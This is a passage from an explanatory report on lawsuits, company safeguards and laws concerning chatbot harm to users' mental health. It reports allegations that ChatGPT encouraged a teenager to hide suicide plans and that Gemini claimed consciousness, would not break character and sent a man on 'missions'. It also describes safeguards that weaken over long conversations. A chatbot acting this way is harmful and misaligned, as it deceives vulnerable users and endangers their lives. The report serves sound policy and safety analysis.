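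Collecting more case reports won't settle whether chatbots cause psychosis. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include about 200,000 new cases a year even if it had no effect, and some of those people would have discussed their delusions with it. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 5%, it would cause another 10,000 cases a year, which no individual doctor could tell apart from the rest. Early-psychosis services could ask every new patient about chatbot use before the first symptoms, then ask similar people who had stayed well about the same period. If both groups had used chatbots equally, it would be unlikely that most of the reported cases were new illnesses caused by chatbots.

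### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. Over the following months, ChatGPT allegedly presented itself as the only one who understood him, told him to hide his plans from his family and gave him instructions.

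In *Objection*, a newsletter by a New York public defender, Orlins reports more figures from the complaint. OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversation continued. His use allegedly rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues he broke its terms of service, told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11, and said people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. It has given the court more of the chats, but these are sealed,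 so outsiders cannot check either side's account.

The two sides' numbers are compatible. If ChatGPT made about 100 referrals, each in reply to a different flagged message, they would cover roughly a quarter of the 377 flagged messages. Even a referral in reply to every flagged message would have offered little protection if other replies encouraged secrecy. The complaint's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT is less damning than it sounds, because each referral to a suicide hotline may also count as a mention.

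The increase in Adam's use of ChatGPT before his death is consistent with the claim that it drew him further in, but also with a worsening crisis that made him turn to it more often. If OpenAI is right that he had earlier suicidal thoughts, the second explanation is more plausible. ChatGPT could still have harmed him, because replies that would not affect someone else can harm a vulnerable person.

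If the allegations are true, the case illustrates a safeguard that weakens in long conversations, a problem OpenAI itself acknowledged the same month. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's policy permitted too much, because in February 2025 the company removed self-harm from a list of content that ChatGPT was not allowed to engage with. OpenAI's account of its self-harm training suggests otherwise, so the company's internal rules from those months would be important evidence. After the suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18.

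### The Gemini and Character.AI cases

The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in October 2025, sued Google in March 2026. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* reports that he began using Gemini that August for writing, shopping and travel plans. The complaint alleges that within days the conversations came to resemble a romance. Gemini allegedly claimed to be conscious, sent him on armed "missions" to free it, and presented his death as a way for them to be together.

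At one point Gavalas asked whether this was a role-playing game. According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, the complaint alleges that Gemini dismissed the question instead of correcting him. Google says Gemini told him it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, since the conversation lasted weeks. A test that checked only whether the model ever mentioned a hotline would have counted this conversation as a success.

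The family and Google give accounts that imply different explanations for how such a system could have passed its checks. The family alleges that Google designed Gemini never to break character and to increase engagement through emotional dependency. If so, the harmful behaviour was permitted. Google says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that AI models are not perfect, which would mean that the safeguards existed but failed during a long exchange. No court appears to have ruled on the question by December 2026.

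Character.AI has faced similar claims. Thubron mentions a lawsuit alleging that a 14-year-old killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The service offers long conversations with fictional characters, so checking whether each reply followed the rules would have been very unlikely to flag the attachment as a failure. If the attachment contributed to his death, this too would be a harmful behaviour that the policy permitted.

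### More recent suits and where they stand

The allegations about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, come closest to describing cumulative harm. According to his family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, until he asked it about Stoicism in January 2026. Over the next three months, it allegedly led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. His parents say that nobody alerted them.

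A reply that explains Nietzsche to a teenager breaks no sensible rule, and a test of single replies should pass it. If the family is right, the danger built up over three months of such replies. The family also alleges that on the night of his death ChatGPT helped him schedule a post to be published afterwards. Such help would not be harmless, and a test could catch it. His family says that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no conflict at home. This would rule out some other explanations, but parents and police may not know everything a 15-year-old is thinking.

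Two other October suits concern psychosis. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they became psychotic. If it did so by affirming false beliefs, their cases would resemble those of the patients described above, but the complaints include no independent medical history. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), who announced all three suits, represent the plaintiffs.

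Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT intensified the mental health crisis of a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT online, and Morrin and colleagues say that in several places it appeared to validate his belief that his mother had poisoned him. The posts make this case easier to examine than most, though he chose which conversations to share. This case and that of the woman who looked for her brother both illustrate an untested behaviour.

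EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the plaintiff's lawyers, describes a second suit against Google. By March 2026, a 13-year-old was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini on a school laptop. Gemini allegedly told her that she had several severe psychological disorders and coached her to hide her distress, without alerting her parents or school. The complaint also alleges that Google's executives knew this model was their most dangerous yet and released it anyway. If so, the checks did not miss the danger, and none of the four ways of passing applies.

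On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits are not independent findings. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December the Habib case was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company. Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

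A verdict for the Raines would mean that a court thought ChatGPT probably contributed to one death. It wouldn't show whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide among its users, which is what researchers want to know. The Raines might also lose because of the terms of service rather than anything ChatGPT wrote. The evidence could be more useful to researchers than the verdict, because a court can order a company to hand over complete chats and internal test results. A neutral expert could then label every message in a case, using definitions fixed in advance, and publish the counts without the text.

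## Monitoring, product limits and law after release

Lawsuits begin after someone has been hurt, but developers and lawmakers can also act while people are still using a product, by monitoring conversations, restricting features or requiring warnings. Most of the measures they have adopted respond to a crisis or a very long session. These would have done little for Ruth, because she never mentioned suicide and read only twenty replies an evening.

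### Notes that carry warning signs between chats

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. Suppose a user writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague, and on Thursday starts a new chat and asks how to find someone's home address. Thursday's request looks harmless on its own. If a model trained for safety reasoning has written a note about Monday's chat, ChatGPT can take that note into account and refuse.

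OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not to personalise replies. Mental health professionals advised the company on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should use it.

OpenAI reports that, with these updates, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It tested GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on conversations it had designed to resemble high-risk situations. The company gave no starting rates. If the figures are relative increases, the earlier system responded safely in at most 72% of the self-harm cases, because a 39% increase from any higher rate would exceed 100%. A rise from 30% to 42% would also fit, and would leave most of the replies unsafe.

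The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat a user as dangerous in a later chat, and the user might not know why. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, so the downside for ordinary users seems small.

Safety summaries can help ChatGPT detect danger that builds up over several chats, but they cover only acute risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI names biology and cybersecurity as areas it may explore next. Extending the summaries to emotional dependence would be difficult. Ruth never makes a dangerous request that a summary could help ChatGPT recognise. OpenAI also says the summaries are not a general memory, but a note about Ruth's sister would have to last for months to be useful, which would make it much like one.

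### Break reminders, trusted contacts and age checks

ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions. Such a reminder depends on the length of one session, not on how often someone comes back. If a chatbot showed one every three hours, a person who talked to it for 2 hours and 50 minutes every evening would spend 510 hours with it in six months and never see a reminder.

When OpenAI described its break reminders in August 2025, it reported no trial of their effect. Some reminders also tell users that they are talking to a machine, but experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this would not make the machine's replies less persuasive. An interruption at midnight might still help someone go to bed. A developer could test this by showing reminders to a randomly chosen half of its heavy users and comparing the two groups' sleep and total hours of use over several months. Total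 hours matter because people may take the break and then return.

A stricter option is to end the conversation. Morrin and colleagues report that Microsoft temporarily capped the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after acknowledging that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. A cap can prevent safeguards from weakening late in a chat, but it can also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, and it has little effect on dependence if the user can immediately start another chat.

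OpenAI was also exploring trusted contacts in August 2025. Users might save a friend's details and reach that friend with one click, or allow ChatGPT to contact someone for them. A friend can notice changes that never appear in a chat. But ChatGPT would make contact only in severe cases, so if Ruth had named her sister, her sister would probably have heard nothing from ChatGPT in six months.

Age checks determine which rules apply to a user. They do not detect harm or protect adults, who make up most of the patients in the case reports. Errors also limit their value. Suppose 10% of a million users are under 18, and a system that predicts age from behaviour correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would apply the stricter rules to 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors.

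### Limits on memory and companion personas

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a less companionable persona would reduce attachment without measurably improving mental health, and that limiting memory would do little. All the participants were adults, but lawmakers have mainly imposed these limits for minors.

New York adopted some of the broadest limits in October 2026. The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars operators from offering twelve kinds of feature to users under 18, including outputs that flatter the user, imply a personal relationship, or encourage secrecy or isolation. The law adds Article 48 to the state's business law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers general assistants as well as companion apps.

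Most of these features are visible in single replies, so the state can check for them without following anyone for months. The law therefore protects children from accumulating harm only if these features are linked to what later happens to them, and the adult trials in earlier sections cannot establish that link.

Article 48 also prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal life that it acquired in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. This may make the chatbot seem less like a friend. But the article's literal wording would also prohibit safety summaries for minors. If a 15-year-old wrote about suicide on Monday, the chatbot could not use that information on Thursday. The state's attorney general can write rules under the law and might resolve the conflict.

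Other terms are vague. According to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, the law prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a teenager asked about nihilism every evening for weeks, a cautious operator might stop its chatbot from asking whether something was wrong.

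### What it would take to follow users

None of these measures shows whether users end up worse off. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group and a panel of users who answer the same questions every few months, starting before they become heavy users if possible.

Such a panel would suit common, gradual harms but not rare ones. At the rate of new psychosis assumed in the section on case reports, a panel of 20,000 people would include only about five new cases a year. Starting with patients makes more sense for rare harms, as in Morrin and colleagues' proposal to link donated transcripts to health records.

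Morrin and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of mental health chatbots used very different outcome measures, which makes their results hard to combine, and that a questionnaire that suits most adults may not suit teenagers or people with severe mental illness. They also suggest time-to-event analysis, a method that estimates how long it takes for something to first happen. They would count the exchanges before the first high-risk sign. In a panel, researchers could instead count the weeks before someone first stopped seeing friends.

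Linking the records would reduce privacy considerably, because they would show both what someone told a chatbot and when they were in hospital. Morrin and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible, storing names separately and allowing access only in secure research environments. Even without a name, months of conversation about a person's job, town and family could identify them. The conversations would also include details about people like Ruth's sister, who never agreed to take part.

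Privacy rights can also leave gaps in the evidence. China's rules let users delete their chat histories and generally require explicit consent before a provider shares them, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). These protections are reasonable, but the remaining chats may not be representative, because people who delete embarrassing chats may differ from those who keep them.

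A developer could run a panel on its own, but outsiders would then depend on the results it chose to publish. A regulator can demand more information. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into how seven companies measure and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires each company to provide its assessments of harm made before and after release, the safeguards it considered, and its reasons for rejecting any of them. The companies must also submit research, including A/B tests, on links between their products and negative effects, including effects that extended or excessive use may cause.

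The FTC also asked for the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of the time users spend on each product per day and per month. These figures reveal heavy use that an average would hide but, like OpenAI's weekly estimates, they do not show whether the same people are affected each time. The order also demands existing research, but a company that had never studied its users over time would have no long-term study to submit.

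### What the law requires

The FTC inquiry is a demand for information and does not require companies to change their products. The table compares it with five sets of legal rules.

| Rules or inquiry | Notice to users | Crisis protocol | Measurement of users over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If users could mistake the chatbot for a human; every three hours for known minors | Yes | No, only a yearly count of crisis referrals |
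| New York, Article 47 | At the start and every three hours | Yes | No |
| New York, Article 48 (minors) | No | No, but it prohibits outputs that promote self-harm | No |
| China, 2026 measures | Yes, with reminders every two hours and at signs of dependence | Yes, including contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Partly, because safety assessments cover usage time |
| FTC inquiry | No | No | No, but it demands existing data and research |
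| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | No | No | No |

**California.** California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as aimed at "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in replies about self-harm. The duties in the final text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), mostly concern self-harm and protecting minors. They apply to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

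From July 2027, operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to such services more than 100 times. The state could not tell 100 referrals for one person from one referral each for 100 people, because the reports must not identify users. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law does not require them to check whether suicidal ideation increases with use.

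California added a law in September 2026 that requires developers to assess their chatbots' risks to children and submit to an independent audit, Boston 25 News reports. The law's ability to detect accumulating harm will depend on whether the assessments cover children's experiences over time or only the model's replies.

**New York.** The State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) created Article 47, which took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Unlike Article 48, it also protects adults. But it covers only systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Ruth's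 assistant might fall outside it, even though she confided in it every evening.

**China.** The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reports that the Chinese rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and aim to curb emotional dependence on companion chatbots. Under the rules, translated in full into Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage real relationships. They also may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service, or prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI.

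To comply, a provider has to look for dependence, which the American laws in the table do not require. But the rules set no threshold for dependence. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would find it extremely difficult to turn an earlier draft of the rules into concrete measures.

Providers must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, change it significantly, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they spend on the service and how the provider handles crises, but usage time alone is a poor measure of harm. The rules also exclude work assistants and question-answering services that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, although people may confide in those too. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the rules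 for identifying vulnerable people by a single criterion, and proposes also considering mental state and testing for risk in advance.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain harmful manipulative techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, one of the introductory passages that give the law's reasons and help courts interpret it, explicitly includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The ban does not require the provider to have intended the harm. This could matter for sycophancy, which can result from training on approval even when nobody wants to hurt users.

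A regulator would still have to show that the system materially distorted people's behaviour and caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to. Counting manipulative phrases would probably not be enough, because Akbulut and colleagues found that such counts did not consistently predict a model's influence. The regulator would need evidence about users over time, and the ban does not require anyone to collect it.

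### Paternalism, surveillance and loss of support

Adults may reasonably object to a company or government deciding how attached they can become to a chatbot. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) contrasts state laws in New York and California with a draft of the Chinese rules. The state laws leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their place in society. New York has since moved closer to the Chinese draft's approach for minors.

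Even if use changes what people want, it is hard to justify overruling someone who is content. A notice showing people how many hours they spend with a chatbot each month would let them decide for themselves how much to use it. It would also show their accumulated use, which a reminder based on one session cannot do.

The objection about surveillance is stronger for measures that involve other people. China's rules require the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user is clearly at risk of suicide. Because such cases are rare, nearly four of every five alerts would be mistaken if the classifier were as accurate as the hypothetical one in the section on conversation records, unless staff read the flagged chats first. Some users might also stop mentioning suicide if they knew their parents would hear about it.

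OpenAI, by contrast, said in August 2025 that human reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. It was also considering letting ChatGPT alert a trusted contact, but only if the user opted in. This approach protects privacy better than the Chinese rule, but a person who has withdrawn from everyone may have nobody to name.

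Restrictions can also take away support. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, argues that keeping children safe online should not cut them off from tools that help them learn. The group has a commercial interest, but the concern also applies to emotional help. A teenager who would otherwise tell nobody about a problem might benefit from a chatbot that remembered it the next day. Morrin and colleagues warn that safety measures that interrupt too often or seem intrusive may drive people away. Operators would probably see only that such a user had stopped using the service, not whether she had turned to a friend or to a less careful chatbot.
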